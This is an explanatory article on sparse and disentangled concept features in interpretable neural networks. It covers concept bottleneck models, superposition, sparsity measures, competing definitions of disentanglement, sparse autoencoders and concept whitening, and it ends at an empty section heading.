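# Sparse and disentangled concept features in interpretable models

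## What concept features are, and what "sparse" and "disentangled" mean

In machine learning, a concept feature is a quantity inside a model that stands for something a person can name, such as "wing bar" in a photograph of a bird or "past tense" in a sentence. Designers train some models to have such features. In other cases, researchers look for them in an ordinary network after it has been trained. Either way, they usually want only a few features to be active for any one input (sparsity) and each feature to represent only one concept (disentanglement). Both terms have several definitions, and a model can meet one definition while failing another.

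### Layers, activations and feature spaces

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in a layer's output is a neuron, and its value for a given input is the neuron's activation. A layer with d neurons therefore produces an activation vector of d numbers for each input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) treats these vectors as points in a d-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. This is the layer's feature space, which much of the literature calls the latent space. Inputs that produce similar activations lie close together in it.

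Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe and that a person could attach as a label to an input or a patch of it. In images, concepts include scene attributes ("rainy"), whole objects ("person"), parts ("head"), materials, textures and colours. A feature, by contrast, belongs to the model, although many authors use one word for both. The difference matters because a network may compute something useful for which people have no word. For this reason, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, declined to define features as human-understandable properties. They gave the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model. If it found a chemical structure that helps predict folding, people might not understand that structure at first.

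There are three common ways to represent a concept in a feature space. The simplest is to pick a single neuron and use its activation as the concept's score. The second is to pick a direction, a list of weights v with one weight per neuron, and score an activation vector h by the weighted sum v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight differs from zero. Researchers often find the weights for a direction by collecting inputs with and without the concept and training a linear classifier to separate them. The third way is to pick a region, such as a cluster of points, and score an input by how close it is to the cluster's centre. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) review all three in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* and warn that single neurons can be too simple a choice, since networks tend to distribute information over many neurons.

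Some direct evidence supports treating features as directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave a vision network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activation vectors of the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector of the third. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and the pair, and across ten further examples the effect was statistically significant in the feature space but not in the raw pixels. Klindt and colleagues also point out that addition cannot distinguish "blue triangle and red square" from "blue square and red triangle", because both give the same sum.

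### The concept bottleneck model

The most literal way to build named features into a network is the concept bottleneck model, or CBM. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split the network into two functions. The function g maps the input x to a vector of concept scores, and f maps those scores to the label. The prediction, f(g(x)), therefore depends on the input only through the scores.

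Koh and colleagues' bird classifier uses 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for things like wing colour and beak shape. For g, they further trained an existing image network to output 112 scores, one per attribute. For f, they used a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species and predicts the species with the highest sum. They trained the two parts in three ways. "Independent" training fits f to the true attributes. "Sequential" training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces. "Joint" training fits both at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, where the designer chooses λ.

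Because the label depends only on the scores, a person can change the prediction by correcting them. Suppose a photograph shows a bird with a black wing, but the model scores "red wing" high and "black wing" low. The person states the true wing colour, which changes all the wing-colour scores at once. In the sequential and joint models each score is a logit, an unbounded number that a further function turns into a probability, so there is no obvious number for "true". Koh and colleagues set the score of a present attribute to the 95th percentile of its scores in the training data, and the score of an absent one to the 5th percentile. The linear layer then recalculates the species totals from the edited scores.

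Correcting several attribute groups substantially raised accuracy on the birds. In a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, supplying the true values for two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These tests used recorded labels in place of a human expert, so the corrections were never wrong, and in the bird data all members of a species shared the same attributes. Koh and colleagues therefore call those results optimistic. A more worrying result came from a control model, a joint x-ray model trained with very little weight on the concept error. Supplying the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse, because the label layer had learned to use the concept scores as something other than the concepts they were named after.

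### Neurons that respond to unrelated concepts

In networks without such training, single neurons often match no one concept. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reprints an example from 2014, in which Zhou and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activate one neuron of an ordinary vision network show either dining tables or Greek-style buildings. Someone who sees only that this neuron is active cannot tell which of the two is in the photograph. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues report that monosemantic neurons seem rare in large language models, and that in the vision network InceptionV1 a larger share of neurons are polysemantic in the later layers.

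Sometimes neurons respond to more than one concept only because of the choice of axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, start with two concepts on perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores one concept per neuron.

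The harder case is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has axes by using directions that overlap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that two axes hold three concepts. If only red is present, with strength t, the weighted sum along the red arrow gives t and the sums along the other two give −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and the recovery is exact. Recovery fails when all three colours may be present, because a dark red (one third red, no green, no blue) then lands on the same point as a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). If at most two may be present at once, each point again corresponds to exactly one mixture, so superposition works only for concepts that are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five artificial features in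 two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular directions and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of axes. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, but by 2026 Ivanitskiy and colleagues considered the evidence for superposition outside toy models ample.

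### Three places where sparsity can lie

"Sparse" means that most of the numbers in some list are zero, and authors do not always say which list they have in mind.

"Sparse" can mean that few features are active for any one input, which is called activation sparsity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) decomposed a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Their dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), which is less than one in 100,000 for the largest dictionary.

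Sparsity may instead describe the weights behind a class, in which case it is called weight sparsity. The linear layer of the bird classifier has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, and nothing in the architecture forces any of them to be zero. If each species depended on only five attributes, 1,000 weights would remain, and a person could read the rule for a species in one line. The weights can be sparse even when each photograph activates dozens of attributes.

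Sparsity can also mean that the concept set itself is small, such as ten clinical signs for a knee or 112 attributes for a bird. This is separate from how many concepts are active on a given input, since every concept in a short list can be active while almost none are in a dictionary of 34 million. Sparsity in the raw input is less useful for photographs. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

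Two numbers measure activation sparsity. L0 is the count of non-zero activations, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values. Take a layer with five concepts, in the order bed, lamp, curtain, nightstand, airplane:

| Activation vector | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.5 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 5 | 1.5 |
| (0.9, 0.01, 0.6, 0.01, 0.01) | 5 | 1.53 |
| (0.3, 0, 0.2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |

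L0 is closer to what people mean by "few features", but it treats an activation of 0.01 like one of 0.9. Concept scores that are probabilities may come close to zero without ever reaching it, so L0 makes sense for them only after someone sets a threshold. L0 is also awkward to train with, because training moves a network in small steps towards lower error, and a small step from 0.6 to 0.5 leaves L0 unchanged. L1 falls a little with every such step, so designers often add a multiple of L1 to the training error instead. The drawback is that L1 can fall without reducing the number of active concepts, as in the last row, which has a third of the L1 of the first row and just as many active concepts. Templeton and colleagues describe this as a well-known problem of the L1 penalty called "shrinkage", in which the activations that remain come out too small.

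"Sparsity" can have opposite meanings. Mathematicians use it for the L0 of a vector, so a vector with a smaller sparsity is more sparse, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues note with regret. Elhage and colleagues use it for the probability that a feature is zero, so a higher sparsity means the feature is more sparse.

### Three meanings of disentanglement

Loosely, features are disentangled if each represents one concept and changing one feature doesn't change the others. Stricter definitions differ on what it means for a feature to represent a concept.

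Rudin and colleagues define disentanglement by the route that information takes through the network. For a concept c, a layer l and a neuron *neur* in that layer, they require

Signal(c, neur) = Signal(c, l),

where Signal(c, x) is the signal of concept c that passes through x. They leave open how to measure it. The intention is that all information about "lamp" goes through one neuron and all information about "airplane" through another, and that a network then labels a picture "bedroom" because its "bed" and "lamp" neurons are active. They stress that accurate concept scores do not guarantee this. A network can classify every concept correctly while the activations of its concept neurons remain correlated.

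A second definition is statistical. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) equates disentanglement with independence between features. Their joint probability is then a product of one term per feature, p(z₁, …, zₙ) = p(z₁) × … × p(zₙ), so knowing the value of one feature gives no information about the others.

The third definition matches features to concepts one to one. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) cites a version by Eastwood and Williams, in which each axis captures at most one of the factors (underlying variables such as lighting or position) that generated the data. Two axes could both track "bed" and still meet this condition, so a one-to-one match also requires completeness, which means that only one feature captures each concept.

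These definitions give different answers when concepts tend to occur together. In a set of 100 photographs of rooms, for example, 40 might show both a bed and a lamp, 10 only a bed, 10 only a lamp, and 40 neither. Half of the rooms have a bed and half have a lamp, so if the two were independent, 25 photographs would show both, but 40 do.

Suppose one neuron is active exactly when there is a bed, and another exactly when there is a lamp. Each neuron matches its concept completely, but the two cannot be independent, because accurate features reproduce the way beds and lamps occur together. Whether they satisfy Rudin and colleagues' constraint depends on how it is read. As an equation between amounts of information, it holds, since the bed neuron already has all the information the layer has about beds. If it means that no other neuron may have any of that information, it fails, because the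 lamp neuron alone allows a correct guess about whether there is a bed in 80 photographs out of 100.

Suppose we keep the bed neuron but replace the other with one that is active when a room has both a bed and a lamp, or neither. This second neuron is active in 80% of rooms with a bed and 80% of rooms without one, so the two neurons are independent, and together they still determine the contents of every room. But people have no name for the second feature, and we now need both neurons to tell whether a room has a lamp. Editing also goes wrong, because if a person switches off the bed neuron for a room with both objects, the second neuron stays active and the two neurons now describe a room without a lamp.

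A single neuron could have four levels: neither, bed only, lamp only, and both. It would satisfy the constraint for each concept separately, since all the signal about beds and all the signal about lamps passes through it, but it would be as polysemantic as the neuron for tables and temples. The constraint gives clean features only if every concept has its own neuron, as Rudin and colleagues intend.

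Of the three definitions, independence suits named concepts worst. Schwalbe notes that the concepts in a bottleneck are often dependent, whereas the classical methods look for independent factors. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) argues that perfect disentanglement also fits such data less well, because a generative model that treats correlated factors as independent gives probability to combinations that the data rarely or never contain. In the example, it would predict 25 rooms with only a bed, where there are 10. Two later proposals drop the independence assumption. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, require variables that are sufficient and minimal, which roughly means that each holds all the information about its factor and nothing else. The plain bed neuron and lamp neuron would qualify.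 *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) characterises factors by how they act on the observation, such as how a lamp changes the picture, regardless of how often lamps stand next to beds.

### More concepts than dimensions

The classical definitions also assume that there are no more factors than axes, since every factor needs an axis and each axis captures at most one factor. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* states this assumption explicitly and says that real data more likely have more factors than axes. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition is a major reason why disentanglement has proved difficult. In their view, a few variables, such as an object's orientation, matter a lot, but a very large number of rare and individually unimportant ones may together matter just as much.

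Dictionary methods start from that second picture. According to Templeton and colleagues, the disentanglement literature deals with at most as many features as dimensions, while dictionary learning deals with more features than dimensions. Sparsity makes the larger number workable. Klindt and colleagues cite the standard result that, if at most K of N concepts are active at once, a layer needs a width of the order of K log(N/K) for a suitable method to recover them. For ten active concepts out of a million, that is about 115 dimensions, up to a constant factor. But according to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination of active concepts needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active.

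When the dictionary has more entries than there are neurons, its entries can still be disentangled in the sense of matching concepts one to one, but the neurons cannot. The entries also cannot all be perpendicular, so *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes an edit as a change to one entry rather than to one independent coordinate. In the colour example, adding one unit of red lowers the readings along the green and blue arrows by half a unit each.

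## Reasons for wanting sparse and disentangled concepts

Researchers give four main arguments for sparse and disentangled features. Short explanations are easier to follow, separate features make a decision easier to trace, sparse predictors can learn better from disentangled features, and most inputs contain only a few of all possible concepts. Each argument has some support but depends on conditions that real concepts often don't meet.

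### Short explanations

People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so an explanation with many parts is hard to follow. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how to evaluate explanations, finds that many authors ask for concise explanations for this reason, though only studies with human readers can show how much conciseness helps.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed a classifier whose own computation is a short explanation. They started from linear regression, which is easy to read because each input means something, each weight gives the size and sign of that input's effect, and the effects simply add up. Single pixels mean very little, so they replaced the inputs with k learned concepts. They also let the weights depend on the input, which gives the model much more flexibility:

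f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The activation hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the input x, and the relevance θᵢ(x) measures how much the concept counts for or against a class on that input. A concept with activation 0.8 and relevance 2 adds 1.6 to the class's score, while one with activation 0.5 and relevance −1 subtracts 0.5. The number of concepts, k, has to be small so that a person can read the whole list.

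Because a neural network computes the relevances, they could change completely between two nearly identical images, and then the explanation would be of little use. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a penalty to the training error:

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

The first term is how the output changes when the input changes slightly. The second is how it would change if the relevances stayed fixed, where J(x) contains the rates at which the concepts change. When the two agree, the model behaves like a linear model near x.

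"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" sets three requirements for concepts: fidelity, diversity and grounding. Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information about the input, which the paper enforces by training a second network to rebuild the input from the concept activations. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent an input, which the paper enforces through sparsity. Grounding means that a person can understand each concept immediately, so the paper shows the training examples that activate each concept most.

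Sparsity is only a rough substitute for diversity. Suppose two features respond to the same diagonal stroke, each with activation 0.5. Their L1 norm is 1, the same as for a single feature with activation 1, so merging them would not reduce an L1 penalty. Learned concepts can also be poorly grounded. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compared five concepts that a self-explaining network had learned for handwritten digits with four chosen by people: loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. Three of the learned concepts corresponded well to the loop, vertical line and horizontal line, but the other two matched none of the four well.

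The self-explaining network classified 99.03% of the digits correctly, but digits are easy to classify. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, criticise the original design for its low accuracy on harder data and use a different kind of sparsity. Their network has 50 features and connects each class to about five of them, with weights that can only be zero, one positive value or one negative value. They compared it with an ordinary dense final layer, and with a layer that keeps at most five weights per class on average but leaves the features unchanged. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

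| Final layer | Birds | Birds with misleading backgrounds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 86.7 | 39.4 | 76.1 |
| Sparse, features unchanged | 77.7 | 36.0 | 58.0 |
| Sparse, features retrained (Q-SENN) | 85.9 | 67.3 | 74.3 |

Cutting the weights of a finished network lowers accuracy by 9 points on the birds and 18 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Letting the features adapt to the sparse layer recovers most of that loss. In the middle column, where each species appears against a typical background during training but not during testing, the sparse model does far better than the dense one. Norrenbrock and colleagues attribute this to repeated rounds of retraining, which removed connections that relied on the background.

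Using the same number of features for every class, as *CHiQPM* (2025) does, also makes classes easier to compare. If two classes share all but one feature, a reader can point to the one that separates them.

For data in tables, short models are sometimes as accurate as longer ones. Rudin and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It may need more than 130 variables, and typing errors in those variables have affected decisions about people. It seems to be no more accurate than a decision tree with only a couple of variables, which a defendant could check by hand. Rudin and colleagues nevertheless say that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, and that sparsity is only one part of interpretability.

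A small concept set also makes it easier to tell whether the concepts' names matter. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) replaced meaningful concepts with random ones and found that a large enough random set still predicted fairly well on data like the training data. Random concepts failed when the set was small or the data changed. Good accuracy with hundreds of concepts is therefore weak evidence that their names matter.

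Short explanations can leave out concepts that matter. If a bed and a lamp are enough to make a network output "bedroom", a bed and a nightstand may be enough too, and a reader shown only one pair won't know about the other. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found thousands of different concept explanations for a single image, but they overlapped a lot across images. For most of the behaviours studied, ten explanations or fewer were enough to cover every image, and explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. This supports using short explanations for a model's general behaviour more than using a single short explanation for one decision.

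A concept can also predict the answer without having caused it. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) trains one network to select a few concepts from which a second network can recover the class, and states that this gives no causal guarantee. For example, a nightstand may reveal that a room is a bedroom even if the original classifier did not use it.

### Tracing a decision

In Rudin and colleagues' example, a network calls a picture a bedroom because of the bed and the lamp. A person can see whether the picture contains a bed and a lamp, but it is harder to check whether the network relied on them. The obvious test is to switch off the lamp feature and see how much the bedroom score falls, but this works only if that feature carries all the network's information about lamps and no other information.

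Suppose the bedroom score is 2 × bed + 1 × lamp, and the lamp feature has activation 1 whenever there is a lamp. If a lamp also raises the bed feature by 0.3, it adds 1.6 to the score, but the explanation attributes only 1 to it. Switching off the lamp feature leaves the other 0.6 in place. If the lamp feature also responds to windows, the explanation attributes to lamps what windows added to the score.

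Rudin and colleagues argue against training an accurate lamp detector. The network may need only the lamp's light and not its body, and forcing it to detect whole lamps could then reduce its accuracy. They would rather take whatever information about lamps the network does use and keep it on one path through the network. That makes it easier to find out when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. It doesn't necessarily increase trust in the model, since people may find reasons to distrust it. Elhage and colleagues value separable features because they let people reason about a network without keeping all of it in mind.

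Separate features in one layer are not enough, however, because later layers can use a single feature for several purposes. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificially generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features carried information about only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over several features. A classifier generally needed about ten of a concept's features to reach its full accuracy.

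Mueller and colleagues then steered the best feature for each concept. Changing one feature often affected several concepts in the model's output, even though the features hardly interacted with each other. Looking only at which concept each feature tracked would have suggested cleaner results. Rudin and colleagues' argument therefore requires the effects of each feature to stay separate all the way to the output, which is a stronger condition than having separate axes in one layer. A builder can check this only by changing features and observing the output.

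### Sparse prediction from disentangled features

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason for wanting both properties together. The paper assumes that every input has m true factors, such as the colour and size of an object, which form a vector z. The label depends on Wz, where W is a matrix of weights with one column per factor. Only ℓ of the m columns contain a non-zero weight, so the task uses only ℓ factors.

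The learned features are u = Lz, where z is the vector of factors and L is an invertible matrix. The features are disentangled if L only reorders and rescales the factors, and entangled if L mixes them. Entangled features still contain all the information in z because L is invertible.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that when a predictor may use any number of features, the best fit gives identical predictions for entangled and disentangled features, because the predictor's weights can undo the mixing matrix L. They also prove that, with unlimited data, the best weights on the learned features are WL⁻¹. For disentangled features, this matrix has the same number of non-zero columns as W, so a predictor limited to ℓ features can still reach the lowest possible loss. For entangled features, WL⁻¹ may have more non-zero columns, in which case the designer must allow more features or accept a worse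 fit.

Two factors are enough to see this. Let z₁ measure how much a picture shows of a bed and z₂ how much it shows of a lamp, and suppose the label depends only on the bed. The weights on (z₁, z₂) are (1, 0). Now rotate the features by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

To recover z₁, the predictor has to compute (u₁ − u₂)/√2, so it needs two non-zero weights, about 0.71 and −0.71, instead of one. If the designer allows only one non-zero weight, and the two factors are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best predictor misses half of the variation in the label.

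Rotation can also reduce the number of weights needed. If the label depended on z₁ + z₂, the original features would need two weights and the rotated ones only one. Mixing also does no harm when it affects only factors the task ignores. Lachapelle and colleagues' argument therefore supports named concepts only if real tasks depend on few of those concepts, rather than on few mixtures of them.

The advantage was limited in their simulations. They fitted linear regressions with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights to zero, and with a penalty on squared weights, which only makes them smaller. The L1 penalty with disentangled features gave the lowest test error when 5% of the factors mattered and there were very few training examples. With more examples, all the combinations of penalty and features performed about equally well. Sparsity helps in the first case because it reduces overfitting, and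 disentanglement ensures that sparsity doesn't exclude the right answer.

Lachapelle and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. If many tasks share one set of features, and the predictor for each task uses no more features than the task has relevant factors, then the features that fit best must be disentangled. This holds under several assumptions:

- The label distribution determines the predictor's output uniquely.
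- The true factors vary enough that they don't all stay within a smaller subspace.
- There are infinitely many tasks, and their weights vary enough, including among tasks that use the same factors.
- For every factor, the tasks that do not use it together cover all the other factors.

With only a bed and a lamp, the last assumption requires some tasks to depend on the bed alone and others on the lamp alone. If every task that used the lamp also used the bed, separating the two would not be guaranteed.

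This result does not require the factors to be independent, so it is more useful for real concepts than the classical approach. In tests on pictures of simple 3D shapes, Lachapelle and colleagues' method recovered the factors even when they were strongly correlated, while a method that assumes independence did much worse. The method needs labels because recovering factors from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions. On ordinary photographs, where the true factors are unknown, sparse predictors matched the accuracy of dense ones up to a point but did not beat them.

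This result concerns weight sparsity and assumes exactly as many features as factors, so it does not directly support sparse activations or dictionaries with more entries than the layer has neurons.

### Few concepts per input

The argument for sparse activations is based on what the world is like, not on what the reader needs. Klindt and colleagues write that each image contains only a small part of all possible objects, so the variables behind it are probably sparse. A photograph of a kitchen, for example, contains no elephants or glaciers. If a representation of that photograph had thousands of active concepts, most of them would have to be wrong, or would not be concepts in the usual sense.

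The number of concepts in an input depends on what counts as a concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, suggest that the word "Canada" might activate "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" all at once. Similarly, a photograph of a sparrow also shows a bird and an animal. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that activating both a broad concept and a narrower one inside it increases the sparsity penalty. Training can then lead to feature absorption, in which a "bird" feature doesn't activate for sparrows because the "sparrow" feature already covers them. The code is sparser, but anyone who uses the "bird" feature to find birds will miss some.

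Another problem is that when concepts often occur together, a strict sparsity limit can favor entries that mix them. In the earlier example of 100 rooms, 40 have both a bed and a lamp, 10 have only a bed and 10 have only a lamp. Suppose each object present has the value 1 and a dictionary may use only one entry per room. A dictionary with separate entries for "bed" and "lamp" misses one object in each of the 40 rooms that have both, for a total squared error of 40. A dictionary with entries for "bed" and "bed and lamp together" reproduces those 40 rooms exactly. It makes errors only in the 10 rooms with just a lamp, at 0.5 each, for a total of 5. The mixed dictionary therefore has the lower error, even though it has no entry for lamps alone. If two entries may be active at once, the separate dictionary makes no errors.

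Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect when they trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. One test used five features, with two active on average. An autoencoder with an average L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they lowered the L0 to 1.8, the autoencoder moved away from the correct solution, even though they had started it there, and mixed part of one feature into the four correlated with it. Negative correlations caused similar errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry might gain a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter because the two rarely appear together.

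In a larger test, with 50 features and 11 active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the L0 to 5. The trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. So better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not mean better features. Setting the L0 too high also caused mixing, but many features remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. They conclude that most sparse autoencoders in use have an L0 that is too low.

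A stronger sparsity penalty can sometimes keep features separate. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a small autoencoder with too few entries for the features in its data. One feature was active 20% of the time when another was present and 10% of the time when the other was absent. The autoencoder mixed the two features under a weak L1 penalty, but not under one 100 times stronger. The argument from the world supports matching the number of concepts actually present, which may require more or less sparsity than a designer first chose.

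### Concepts with more than one dimension

All of these arguments are harder to apply when a concept is not simply present or absent. Rudin and colleagues mention a patient's age and the size of a tumour, which many methods can handle only after someone chooses a threshold. A single feature could in principle represent either as a number. Days of the week are more difficult, because a scale from 1 to 7 puts Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are adjacent. Placing the days on a circle keeps them adjacent but requires two coordinates.

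*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes such shapes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for days of the week form a loop, and those for colours form a curved surface on which hue runs in a circle and lightness varies separately. Gradually moving the activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's output smoothly, so the model uses the shape.

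A sparse autoencoder can represent a loop, such as the days of the week, in two useful ways. It can use the same two or so features for every day, whose activations together give the position on the loop, or it can use many features that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders tend to produce an inefficient mixture of both. Someone examining one feature at a time may then see a detector for "midweek" and never notice the loop. Steering that feature alone can also push the model's activations off the loop, to a point that corresponds to no day. For these concepts, it makes more sense to keep groups of features separate from one another than to require each feature to represent a whole concept.

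### When not to ask for sparsity or disentanglement

Some systems need neither sparse nor disentangled concepts. Rudin and colleagues give the examples of advertising, where the stakes are low, and outlining the chambers of the heart in a scan, where a doctor can see and correct the result.

Sparsity is a poor choice when a prediction depends on many concepts that each contribute a little. With plenty of data, there is also less overfitting for it to prevent. A short list of concepts is also poorly suited to an audit. Someone checking whether a model uses race needs to see small contributions, and a list of the top five concepts leaves out race if it ranks sixth. For sparse dictionaries, when the right L0 (the number of active features) is unknown, the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest starting with a high L0 and lowering it. In their tests, autoencoders that started too high ended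 up with the correct features, while those that started too low did not fully recover.

Disentangling a whole layer is unnecessary when a user only wants to detect a few known concepts. Mueller and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on labelled examples of each concept identified the concepts much better than sparse autoencoders did, until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9.

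## Giving each concept its own axis

The simplest layout for named concepts gives each one its own axis of the feature space. With labelled examples of each concept, training can align the axes with the concepts. Without examples, researchers have tried to find the right axes from the statistics of the data, but a theorem from 2018 shows that independence between features is not enough to identify them. In some cases, pairs of related inputs can replace the labels.

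### Why directions in an ordinary network can mislead

A direction fitted to a trained network may reveal little about a concept if the activation vectors are poorly distributed in the feature space. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes two such distributions. In the first, all the vectors lie far from the origin on the same side, so the directions from the origin to "airplane" and "bed" images are almost the same. In the second, the vectors are centred on the origin but form a long, thin cloud because the channels are correlated, so two unrelated concepts at the same end of the cloud look similar.

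Many image networks already use batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation over a batch of inputs. This fixes the first problem but not the second, because it treats each channel separately and leaves the correlations between channels in place.

### Concept whitening, step by step

Chen, Bei and Rudin replace one batch normalisation layer with a module that also removes the correlations and then lines up the axes with chosen concepts. The user picks k concepts and collects example images for each. These can come from a separate collection, so the main training images need no concept labels. For a layer with d channels, the module does three things to each activation vector z:

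1. It subtracts the mean μ of the current batch.
2. It multiplies the result by a matrix W that satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. This is called whitening. Afterwards every axis has variance 1 and every pair of axes has correlation 0, so the covariance matrix is the identity.
3. It multiplies by Qᵀ, where the columns q₁, …, q_d of the matrix Q have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Such a matrix is called orthogonal, and multiplying by it rotates the points (or reflects them) without changing any angle between them.

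Step 3 is possible because whitened data stay white under any rotation. That leaves Q free to serve the concepts. Writing ψ(x) for the whitened activation of input x, the training maximises

Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀψ(x) over the examples x of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I.

In words, the examples of each concept should score as high as possible on that concept's axis, while the axes stay perpendicular.

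Suppose a layer has two channels, each with variance 1, and the covariance between them is 0.8. Measured from the mean, the examples of one concept average (1, 0.6) and those of another average (0.6, 1). The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it is 1.2/1.36 = 0.88, so the concepts look nearly alike.

The cloud's variance is 1.8 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.2 across it. Whitening divides the position along each of these two directions by its standard deviation. With these directions as the new axes, the averages become (0.84, −0.63) and (0.84, 0.63), and the cosine falls to 0.28. The concepts are now well separated, but both still score 0.84 on the first axis. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives (1.04, 0.15) and (0.15, 1.04), and the sum in the objective rises from about 1.5 to about 2.1. Each concept still scores 0.15 on the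 other's axis because the cosine remains 0.28.

Whitening can also make perpendicular concepts less perpendicular. With the same covariance, two concepts with means of (1, 0) and (0, 1) start out perpendicular but have a cosine of −0.8 after whitening. This can happen because whitening makes the axes uncorrelated over all the inputs, which doesn't guarantee that the concepts are perpendicular.

An ordinary training step would soon make the columns of Q stop being perpendicular. Chen and colleagues therefore update it with a formula called the Cayley transform:

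A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

Q_new = (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q

In the gradient matrix G, the column for concept j is minus the average whitened activation of that concept's examples, and the columns for axes without a concept are zero. A changes sign when transposed, which makes the factor in front of Q a rotation, so Q stays orthogonal. A search sets the step size η at each update. In the two-channel example, a step size of 0.1 turns the axes by about 8 of the required 45 degrees, and A shrinks to zero as the rotation reaches 45 degrees.

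Training alternates between two tasks. The main task, such as classifying scenes, trains the rest of the network while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches, the concept examples update Q while everything else stays fixed. The concept examples therefore only turn the axes towards information the layer already contains about each concept, and don't train the network to detect it. In a concept bottleneck, by contrast, the concept labels train the layers that produce the scores.

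Each channel of an image network produces a grid of values, one for each region of the picture, and the module has to turn this grid into one number. Chen and colleagues take the maximum within small patches and then average these maxima. A plain average worked well in early layers, where colour and texture fill the whole image, but less well in late layers, where an object may occupy only one region. Taking the largest value in the whole grid worked less well in early layers for two of the three concepts they tested.

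### What concept whitening achieved

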